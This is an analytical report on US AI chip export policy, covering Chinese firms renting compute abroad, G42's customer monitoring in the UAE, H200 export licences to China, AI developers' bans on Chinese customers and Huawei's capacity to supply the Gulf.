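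Nscale, OpenAI's partner in Norway and the UK, had about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, noted that Nscale's filings for its planned US stock-market listing did not mention ByteDance directly. Nscale was legally renting advanced American chips to a Chinese developer in a country that needs no licence to buy them.

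Renting chips is in some ways less useful to China than owning them. A provider can cut off a customer, and a weapon that must make decisions on the battlefield needs its own chips. Chinese law also restricts moving private data abroad, so some training for particular clients has to stay in China. Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. These limits do little to address the main American worry, since Alibaba and ByteDance could train some of their strongest models on rented chips.

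### The new limits on renting

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. Downing reported that by early November Nvidia had required its overseas cloud partners to reserve 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers. That would have slowed the rentals but left nearly half the capacity available to Chinese companies.

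BIS's November 2026 rule goes much further. It requires a licence for rentals starting at 12 million TPP, and every rental in the table is well above that. According to Faisal's *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (2026), Nscale must now seek a licence to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland. Existing operators have 90 days to get one, so the large rentals could continue until about February 2027 even if BIS refuses every application.

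The rule will be hard to enforce. A Chinese developer could rent through a shell company, or divide its work among several data centres and stay below the limit at each. Six months before the rule, Tan also warned that BIS was already struggling to police physical exports and that much of the checking would fall to cloud companies, which would have to investigate some of their best customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to enforce a rule it did not write, which it credited to the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen with a BIS rule before. Bills in Congress would give BIS clearer authority over remote access.

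### Why the rentals were not in the Gulf

The export rules help explain why Chinese companies rented computing power in Malaysia and Indonesia. Until November 2026, exports of advanced AI chips to those countries needed no licence, so BIS could not attach conditions on who used them. Exports to Gulf buyers did need licences, which could carry conditions like the ban on Chinese use of Microsoft's UAE facility. Gulf data centres were also smaller than those in Southeast Asia and came later.

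In the UAE, G42 could probably have legally rented some new chips to a Chinese company between July 2026, when it stopped needing licences, and 19 November, when the limit on renting took effect. It is not known to have done so, and the first buildings of Stargate UAE were still unfinished.

The Financial Times article in The Irish Times says that Chinese companies were "expanding access to data centres in other regions such as the Middle East", but it does not name a company, site or type of chip there. The sentence follows a passage about serving overseas customers, so it may refer to ordinary cloud services rather than to training Chinese models.

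In Saudi Arabia, Humain has not published a list of the foreign customers using its AMD systems, and nothing suggests that any are Chinese developers. The main protection there is that Humain still needs licences, so the US Commerce Department can set conditions on them.

### What G42's monitoring can catch

In the UAE, much depends on how well G42 checks its customers. In March 2026, the State Department described G42's compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, as "already operational", according to Bloomberg Government.

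G42 told Semafor in October 2025, when it was pressing for chips, that it screens customers, staff and visitors and does not let Chinese nationals work at its data centres. It said the sites are locked and contain only Western hardware. The computing systems are separate from the cameras and cooling equipment, so an intruder cannot use a weakness in one to get into the other. According to G42, sensors and software record what happens inside, including changes in computing load that could mean a customer is training a dangerously large AI model.

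These measures should make it hard to steal a rack or secretly run a huge training job. It is harder for G42 to check who is behind a customer. If a company such as ByteDance's Spring applied for capacity, G42 would have to trace it to its Chinese parent, and a developer trying to hide could put more companies in between. The developer could also rent chips from one of G42's legitimate customers, which might seem to be using them itself.

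Computing load also doesn't reliably show what a customer is doing. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, so it should stand out. A Chinese developer would be harder to spot if it used a few hundred chips to adapt an existing model or answer its users' requests, because many ordinary customers do the same. G42 could inspect the work more closely, but customers such as banks and governments may refuse to let it see their data.

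G42 runs this system, so American officials normally see only what the company reports or what an audit uncovers. Jacob Helberg of the State Department told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build the proposed "common operating picture" so that American policymakers could confirm that nobody was using its clusters in breach of US export rules. He called it "unprecedented" and said other countries might adopt it, TNW reported.

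A month later, the State Department said only that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the idea. It is unclear whether the system works now or what officials would see. Live readings from the machines would be much more useful than G42's monthly summaries, and customers' names would be more useful still. Even a good system would cover only the clusters G42 owns, so OpenAI, Microsoft and the other American companies would have to police their own customers in the UAE.

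G42 may also be reluctant to share much information with the US government. Semafor reported that G42 began building secure data centres partly because the UAE disliked a 2018 American law that lets US investigators demand data that American cloud companies hold abroad. G42 hopes to sell computing services to other governments, and some may choose an Emirati company because they do not want American officials to see their work.

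### Can the United States trust G42?

G42's monitoring protects well against dishonest customers but much less against G42's own managers, who, if dishonest, could change the records or not report problems. Critics therefore point to the company's past ties to China. It used Huawei equipment and held about $100 million of ByteDance shares through its investment arm, according to Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*.

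Mattone also cites a Financial Times report that a US intelligence assessment in 2022 found that G42 had passed technology to Huawei and that China later used it to improve its air-to-air missiles. G42 called this "false and defamatory". The Biden administration considered putting the company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to particular firms. Its later approval of Microsoft's chip exports to the UAE is weak evidence of whether it trusted G42, because Microsoft runs those chips itself.

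G42 says it cut its business ties with Chinese companies in November 2023, and it has since sold its Chinese investments. Helberg told Congress that he had done thorough due diligence and that, to the best of his knowledge, the ties were gone. The UAE's trade minister has also dismissed warnings that Gulf chips could reach China. All three have an interest in the partnership's success, while the critics would like to see the policy fail. Neither the intelligence assessment nor Helberg's due diligence has been published, so outsiders cannot check either side's best evidence.

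The strongest reason to think G42 would refuse a Chinese customer is that it could lose access to American chips. It needs a steady supply for a campus that will take years to build, and BIS could let its approval expire in April 2027. G42 would have less reason to refuse if it won permanent access or had already received most of the chips it wanted.

### The largest route

Diversion is the largest route, according to public figures. Epoch identified alleged cases involving nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and estimated that the total was more than twice that. The rentals in the table add up to about 61,000 chips, or roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio Epoch's figures imply for Blackwells. ByteDance's Malaysian plan accounts for more than half of those. There is no reliable total for subsidiaries' purchases.

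The gap may be smaller than it looks, because nobody has estimated rented compute as carefully. For example, the table leaves out most of the compute Alibaba and ByteDance were renting in Southeast Asia. Tan thinks their most advanced models depended mainly on those rented chips, so renting may have mattered more than smuggling for the models that most worry Washington. If BIS enforces its new rule well, renting should shrink in 2027, though some of the demand may shift to smuggling.

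Both routes run mainly through Southeast Asia rather than the Gulf, and Malaysia in particular appears in the evidence for each. That could change as the Gulf gets more chips. The finished UAE campus could hold 2.5 million, according to Mattone. If Chinese developers could use a tenth of those, they would gain about as much compute as Epoch thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

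## What do American companies sell to Chinese firms?

American chip makers sell Chinese firms processors that are weaker than their best ones. Some of these chips need an export licence, and BIS approved the sale of nearly 880,000 of them in the six months from December 2025. Far fewer have reached mainland China, mainly because the Chinese government has held back imports. Leading American AI developers mostly refuse Chinese customers, but other American technology companies still run laboratories and offer cloud services and other products in China.

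### The H20

Nvidia has designed several chips to stay just within US export rules. The 2022 controls blocked sales of its A100 and H100 to China, so it sold slower versions, the A800 and H800. The 2023 rules blocked those too, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, the export rules' measure of processing performance. But it reads data from its memory faster than an H100 does, and memory speed largely determines how quickly a chip can generate text with a trained model. The H20 was therefore weak for training models but good for running them.

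US policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. In April the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory and parts it could no longer use. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to trade talks over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China. This is an example of test 4, since Washington restricted a chip and then relaxed the restriction in return for something.

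In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from Nvidia's H20 and AMD's equivalent, the MI308. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law bars BIS from charging for licences.

Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20 chips in the quarter to October 2025, because Beijing discouraged purchases. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials then urged companies to avoid the chip.

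### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) and is good for training models as well as running them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

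BIS made the change in a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, it refused licences for such chips by default. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 TPP, narrowly qualifies.

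The seller must certify that it meets several conditions:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau are no more than half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- Nobody will use the chips for military or intelligence purposes, and the Chinese recipient will screen its own customers, including those who rent the chips remotely.
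- An independent American laboratory has tested each shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

The volume limit allowed Nvidia to send China up to half as many H200s as it had shipped to American users. If it had shipped a million to American users, it could send 500,000 to China, so Americans would get at least two-thirds of the combined total. The H200 had been on sale since 2024, so Nvidia had a large base of American sales to count.

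The laboratory test also helped the government collect its money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chip must enter the United States to be tested, and the government charges a 25% tariff when it does. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes this detour as how Washington took its share. A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, at least in form. Chips that stay in American data centres are exempt from the tariff.

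The rule covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licenses for exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, or for re-exports of H200s from a third country. BIS can tie a direct sale to a named buyer, a tested shipment and a tariff payment, although American officials have a harder time checking a chip in Shenzhen than one in Singapore.

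Most of the conditions depend on promises. The seller certifies that the buyer is suitable, and the buyer promises to police its own customers. American officials cannot inspect a data centre in China without the Chinese government's cooperation, and a company there would find it hard to refuse that government access to the chips. The performance test is much more reliable because it takes place before the chips leave America.

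### What BIS approved

Licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 export control law to publish some of them. It was the most detailed disclosure under that law, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

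Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to sell 3,444,160 H200-class chips to China. BIS approved 879,868, or about a quarter, across 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The table shows the main buyers, as listed in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
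|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| DiDi, a ride-hailing company | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou, a video app | None listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 | None listed |

These add up to 572,000, so other buyers received approval for about 308,000 more. BIS probably capped each buyer at 75,000 chips from each chip maker, since that figure recurs so often. In a single application in December 2025, Nvidia had asked to send Tencent 445,000 H200s, about six times as many. A buyer could double its allowance by ordering from both makers, as ByteDance and Tencent did.

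Four of the buyers (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD) are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it believes have ties to China's military, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Selling to them does not necessarily breach the rule against military use, because the list does not by itself ban exports, and a large internet company can supply an army while using most of its chips for shopping and video. The list's main effect is to keep companies out of Pentagon contracts. Some of the buyers were added only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cited Bloomberg Law. Tencent was already on the list, having been added in January 2025. Alibaba and Tencent have denied that they are military companies.

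The committee also accused Nvidia of relying on possible smuggling fronts in its applications. It named three firms that appear on several applications and said public reports had raised questions about the risk of chips being diverted through them. Those questions justify an investigation, but they are far from proof that any of the three firms diverted a chip.

How carefully BIS reviewed the applications is also in dispute. Three people told The Information that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The Commerce Department responded to the committee's disclosure by citing the January rule's extra security requirements. Both accounts could be true, and BIS did reject or leave pending requests for three-quarters of the chips that companies sought.

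### How many chips arrived

In the published records, which date from 11 May 2026, BIS had marked the licences "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

By then the main obstacle was China's government, which wants its companies to buy Chinese processors and so decides case by case which H200s may enter the mainland. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training models, but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for running the models afterwards. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a report in The Information that the total might be fewer than 200,000.

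ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August 2026. Most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* noted. One person told Reuters that by November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If "several" means four or five, the mainland had received 40,000 to 50,000 by this route, around 5% of the number BIS approved.

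Two people also told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would pay for only 80,000 H200s. The reported stockpile is also larger than the roughly 580,000 Nvidia chips that BIS could have approved by May, after subtracting AMD's share. Perhaps BIS approved more later and much of the stock is unsold, or perhaps the sources' estimate is too high.

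Whatever its true size, the stockpile is in Hong Kong. US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster points out, so under those rules the chips have already been exported. Only Chinese customs officers are keeping them out of the mainland, and three people told Reuters that small quantities had already crossed by indirect routes. If Beijing let the rest in, China could gain a large amount of compute within weeks without needing a new licence from BIS.

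Kress said on 17 November 2026, the week after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive, that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. AMD has not announced a similar halt and has said only that it complies with export law.

Chinese companies can still buy some Nvidia hardware without a licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, worth more than $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia designed the card for powerful desktop computers, and the buyers plan to use it mainly to run AI models. One source expected Nvidia to fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards. Commercial deliveries should start in early 2027, according to Stan's *Nvidia blames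 “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026).

A year earlier, Chinese firms had shown little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they hoped Washington would soon let them buy something better. They are now placing orders, so they seem to have stopped waiting.

### What AI developers sell

AI developers sell access to their models over the internet. The chip rules do not cover these sales, so developers have largely decided for themselves whether to serve Chinese customers, and the leading ones have chosen not to.

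Anthropic has the stricter policy. It had never offered its Claude models in China, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it barred any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported region, wherever the customer operates. This policy resembles the headquarters rule for chips but has a clearer threshold. It excludes a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore but may not exclude a joint venture in which Tencent holds 40%. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

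OpenAI restricts access by the user's location. It does not support mainland China or Hong Kong, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers there from using its models. When Anthropic introduced its ban on Chinese-owned companies in supported countries, OpenAI's policy had no similar ban. OpenAI's block also left a legal route through Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models and said in 2024 that eligible customers in China could still use them through its data centres abroad.

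Determined users can also evade a ban by hiding who they are. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of getting around its ban on Chinese customers by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they used the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Distillation saves a developer some of the research and compute that the original model needed, so a ban on Chinese customers protects part of the same advantage that the chip controls do.

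Other American companies have closer ties to China:

- **Cloud services.** Microsoft and Amazon both offer cloud computing inside China. Chinese law requires local companies to operate these services, so the American firms have less control than they have over their sites in the Gulf.
- **Research.** Microsoft has run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998. It trained many of the people who went on to lead Chinese AI companies.
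- **Products.** Apple chose Alibaba as a partner for AI features on iPhones sold in China, Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025. American models are not approved for the public there.
- **Open models.** Meta published the weights of its Llama models, which anyone could download. Chinese researchers with military links adapted one of them, Reuters reported in 2024.

None of these gives a Chinese developer many advanced AI chips. The laboratory and the open models passed on knowledge, which the chip controls were not designed to stop.

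### Investment between the two countries

Most American investment in Chinese AI consists of older stakes. ByteDance has said that global investors, including the American firms Susquehanna and General Atlantic, own about 60% of it. Since January 2025, the US Treasury has banned Americans from making new investments in Chinese developers of the most powerful AI models and required them to report new investments in developers of some smaller models. The ban lets investors keep their existing stakes, so American funds can still profit from ByteDance while the US government tries to limit its access to chips.

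Far less Chinese money than Gulf money is visible in American AI developers. No Chinese company is known to own a significant stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States would probably object to such a purchase. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Chinese investors had bought shares in SpaceX, which now owns xAI. ByteDance kept just under 20% of TikTok's American business when it sold control in January 2026, and Abu Dhabi's MGX is also a shareholder in that business. None of these investments is known to come with access to chips or models.

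### Do sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of chip sales argue that the sales slow China's own chip industry. Most AI developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that software to another maker's chips takes time and skilled engineers. As long as Chinese companies can buy decent Nvidia chips, few will switch. Huawei then loses sales and the feedback from demanding customers that would help it improve. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported.

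Events give the argument some support. Huang has said that the restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing, leaving the customers to Chinese chipmakers. Beijing's import limits also suggest that it shares Lutnick's analysis, since it would let Chinese companies buy as many H200s as they liked if it saw no danger in relying on Nvidia.

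But those same limits undermine the policy, which requires Chinese companies to keep choosing Nvidia when their government will not let them. Beijing allows American chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserves much of the work of running models for domestic makers. Huawei keeps its customers and Chinese developers get better models, so China would benefit from the sales without developing the dependence on American chips that the policy was meant to create.

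Dependence is also of little use to Washington unless it is willing to cut off supply, and cutting it off works slowly when the buyer owns the chips. Tencent could keep running its H200s for years after the last delivery, but it could lose access to rented compute in a day.

Opponents argue that China has engineers, electricity and data, and that its AI industry's greatest shortage is of advanced chips. Prices on China's unofficial market support this. By late October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan there, about three times as much as a year earlier, one person told Reuters. A server with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers pay such prices only when they cannot get enough compute in other ways.

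The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, and the MI325X has about a third more, so the 879,868 approved chips equal roughly a million H100s. Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up about a third of China's compute implies a total of some 2 million at the end of 2025. Full delivery would have raised that total by around half. The chips that seem to have reached the mainland added perhaps 2% or 3%.

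Chinese companies would probably buy H200s legally and also keep smuggling and renting chips, because orders for graphics cards are running at ten times the expected supply. Supporters can fairly argue that legal sales replace some smuggling and renting, which makes the true gain smaller, but the shortage limits this effect.

On the evidence so far, opponents of selling the H200 to China have the better argument. Selling chips to keep China dependent on American technology might have worked before 2022, when Beijing had less reason to expect a cut-off. The argument for doing so is stronger for the cheap chips that Chinese companies use in large numbers to run models, because those chips compete directly with Huawei's and add less to China's ability to train new models. Some members of Congress want to restrict the sales by law.

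### How the sales compare with the Gulf approvals

A GB300 is much faster than an H200, so counting chips overstates China's share. The table treats each GB300 as equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, the same ratio it uses for other Blackwell chips.

| Chips | Number | Approximate equivalent in H100s | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved for China, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs | 1 million | Chinese companies |
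| Approved for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Up to 70,000 GB300s | 175,000 | G42, Humain and their tenants, including American companies |
| First 200 MW of Stargate UAE, if full | About 87,000 Blackwells | 220,000 | OpenAI |
| Reported yearly allowance for the UAE | 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips | 1.25 million | American companies, with a fifth for G42 |

BIS approved nearly six times as much compute for China as it did for G42 and Humain. The gap would narrow to about four times if measured on very low-precision calculations, where the GB300 does better. By either measure, if both Gulf companies had secretly handed over every chip approved for them in November 2025, Chinese developers would have gained far less compute than BIS was prepared to let them buy openly.

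The comparison becomes less favourable to the Gulf over time. The 2025 approvals no longer limit G42, and one year at the reported allowance would exceed everything BIS approved for China. But an H200 in a Tencent data centre adds to Chinese compute as soon as it is switched on, while a GB300 in Abu Dhabi does so only if someone diverts it or rents it to a Chinese customer.

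## Would China supply the Gulf if the United States refused?

In 2026, China could not have supplied the Gulf with AI chips at close to the scale the United States planned. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, makes less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia and cannot meet Chinese demand. Huawei could still spare enough chips for a few small government data centres, and Chinese companies already sell the Gulf telecoms equipment and cloud services.

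Supporters of the partnerships often assume that China could supply much more. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that turning Gulf buyers away would push them towards China. If he was right, a refusal would cost American companies sales and give Huawei rich customers without stopping the Gulf from building.

### Does Huawei have chips to spare?

Outsiders have often misjudged how many Ascend AI chips Huawei can make. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year, and that most or all would go to Chinese customers. Epoch AI now estimates the 2025 total at about 800,000.

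Forecasts for 2026 also vary widely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) expected only about 300,000 chips, because Huawei would run short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to a processor. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the 910C, uses two dies, so the plan could have meant as few as 800,000 chips. Epoch's median estimate is 1.5 million chips, which is also the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

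Epoch's estimate is the most detailed, because it traces where Huawei could get memory for each chip model. Half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory instead of HBM. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM.

Huawei's 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total is under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, projected a similar percentage in late 2025.

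Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can make. Huawei recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60% and blamed tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, though some deliveries may come later. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are also moving money budgeted for Nvidia chips to Chinese ones, as Free Malaysia Today's *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reported in December.

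Other Chinese chipmakers would not add much supply. JP Morgan estimated that Cambricon, one of Huawei's main domestic rivals, could get 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from its manufacturer in 2026, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Cambricon sells into the same undersupplied Chinese market as Huawei and competes with it for scarce memory.

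The table shows how much of Huawei's 2026 output the Gulf plans would use up, with a GB300 counted as 2.5 H100s and an Ascend 950 as half an H100.

| Gulf plan | Equivalent in H100s | Ascend 950s needed | Share of Huawei's 2026 computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's November 2025 approval (35,000 GB300s) | 87,500 | 175,000 | 10% |
| First 200 MW of Stargate UAE, if full | 220,000 | 440,000 | 25% |
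| G42's reported yearly share (100,000 chips) | 250,000 | 500,000 | 28% |
| The UAE's whole reported yearly allowance (500,000 chips) | 1.25 million | 2.5 million | 142% |

A US refusal would remove most of the demand in the table, because OpenAI and Microsoft would be very unlikely to fill an Abu Dhabi campus with Huawei chips. China would need to supply only the capacity that Gulf companies want for themselves. But G42's share alone would take more than a quarter of Huawei's output, while Beijing is urging Chinese companies to rely on Huawei instead of Nvidia.

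If Huawei sent 100,000 chips to Riyadh, Chinese developers would have less compute. The US export controls exist mainly to limit that compute, so Washington might not mind the sale.

### Are the chips good enough?

Huawei's 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 but similar memory speed, so, like Nvidia's H20, it is better for running AI models than for training them. Epoch guesses that it costs about $20,000, against $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which would give the two chips the same memory speed per dollar. A Gulf ministry could reasonably use Huawei chips to run a chatbot or translate documents, and cheap electricity would help if the chips used more power than Nvidia's for the same work.

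Training a leading model on Huawei's Ascend chips would be much harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers, so it went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and a Gulf developer would probably have less expert help than DeepSeek had.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest systems are due to link 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's current racks. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thinks designs like this are narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia. Epoch is less convinced, because data can be delayed by congestion between distant chips and Huawei has not published measurements of how often this happens.

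### What Huawei has offered abroad

Huawei has approached Gulf buyers but offered them very few chips. In 2025 it offered customers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand processors, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). It offered its second-best model because it could not make enough 910Cs. By late August 2026 nobody had confirmed a completed export of Ascend chips to any country.

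The next test came in Egypt, where Huawei bid to build government data centres within 12 months using 2,008 chips, with the combined computing power of a few hundred of Nvidia's best. The State Department tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before Xi Jinping visited Cairo in September. Soon after he left, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre built on Nvidia technology (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). American companies could offer far more than Huawei, but the US government hurried only because Huawei had bid.

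Malaysia has been less willing to choose. In September it was leaning towards Huawei's 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $490 million), according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). The Trump administration had warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere in the world could break US export rules. In late October Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim to ask for a role for American companies. The United States then offered $50 million towards the project, according to the Thai newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026).

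By December Malaysia was preparing two systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026). The article, from Bloomberg, relies on unnamed sources, and neither system is known to be running. If the plan goes ahead, Malaysia will keep Huawei and also gain American money.

Malaysia was considering Huawei even though its own companies needed no licence to buy Nvidia's best chips, so selling American chips freely is not enough to keep a country from wanting Chinese ones. Governments may want a second supplier in case the first cuts them off. In July Rubio told diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" in American technology, according to The Star's *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech* (2026). The White House had just briefly barred foreigners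 from the most advanced American AI models.

### Where China is already in the Gulf

Outside chips, Chinese suppliers are well established in the Gulf. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have set up data centres there, and telecoms networks in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain use Chinese equipment, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). Chinese technology companies have signed dozens of agreements with Saudi or Emirati partners since 2018, according to a count cited by Lee. For example, Alibaba's cloud business works on Saudi smart-city projects, and Baidu signed research partnerships on cloud computing and self-driving cars.

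Most of these deals seem small next to the American ones. The largest with a published value is a $206 million joint venture that SenseTime, a Hong Kong facial-recognition company, announced in 2022. Many are for surveillance or city services, which need much less compute than training a large model. But they give Chinese companies local staff and relationships with officials, which would help them sell AI systems later if they had the chips.

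Gulf institutions also use Chinese AI models. Saudi Aramco, which owns nearly half of Humain, said in 2025 that it was running DeepSeek's model in its own data centre. That September, G42 and MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university, released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's open models. Anyone can download an open model and run it on American chips, so the partnerships do nothing to keep Chinese models out. The partnerships may even make these models more useful by giving Gulf companies better hardware to run them on.

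Refusing to sell chips wouldn't remove Chinese technology from the Gulf, and selling them has removed only some of it. G42 gave up its Huawei equipment to win Microsoft's investment, but Emirati phone networks did not have to give up theirs. Supporters of the sales can fairly say that American chips keep Huawei out of the data centres where they are installed, but the evidence does not support the broader claim that they push China out of the Gulf's technology.

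### What would the Gulf states risk?

The UAE could lose a lot by turning to Huawei. American companies run or plan to run much of its AI capacity, and the United States is its main military partner in the war with Iran. Washington could withdraw the benefits of the July 2026 rule, which eased exports of military equipment, commercial satellites and spacecraft as well as chips (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

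Gulf governments do not behave as if they had a ready alternative to US chips. According to Hancock, after Jensen Huang left Nvidia in November 2026, their more immediate worry was that the upheaval could slow Washington's chip approvals. They would have less reason to worry if they could easily switch to Huawei.

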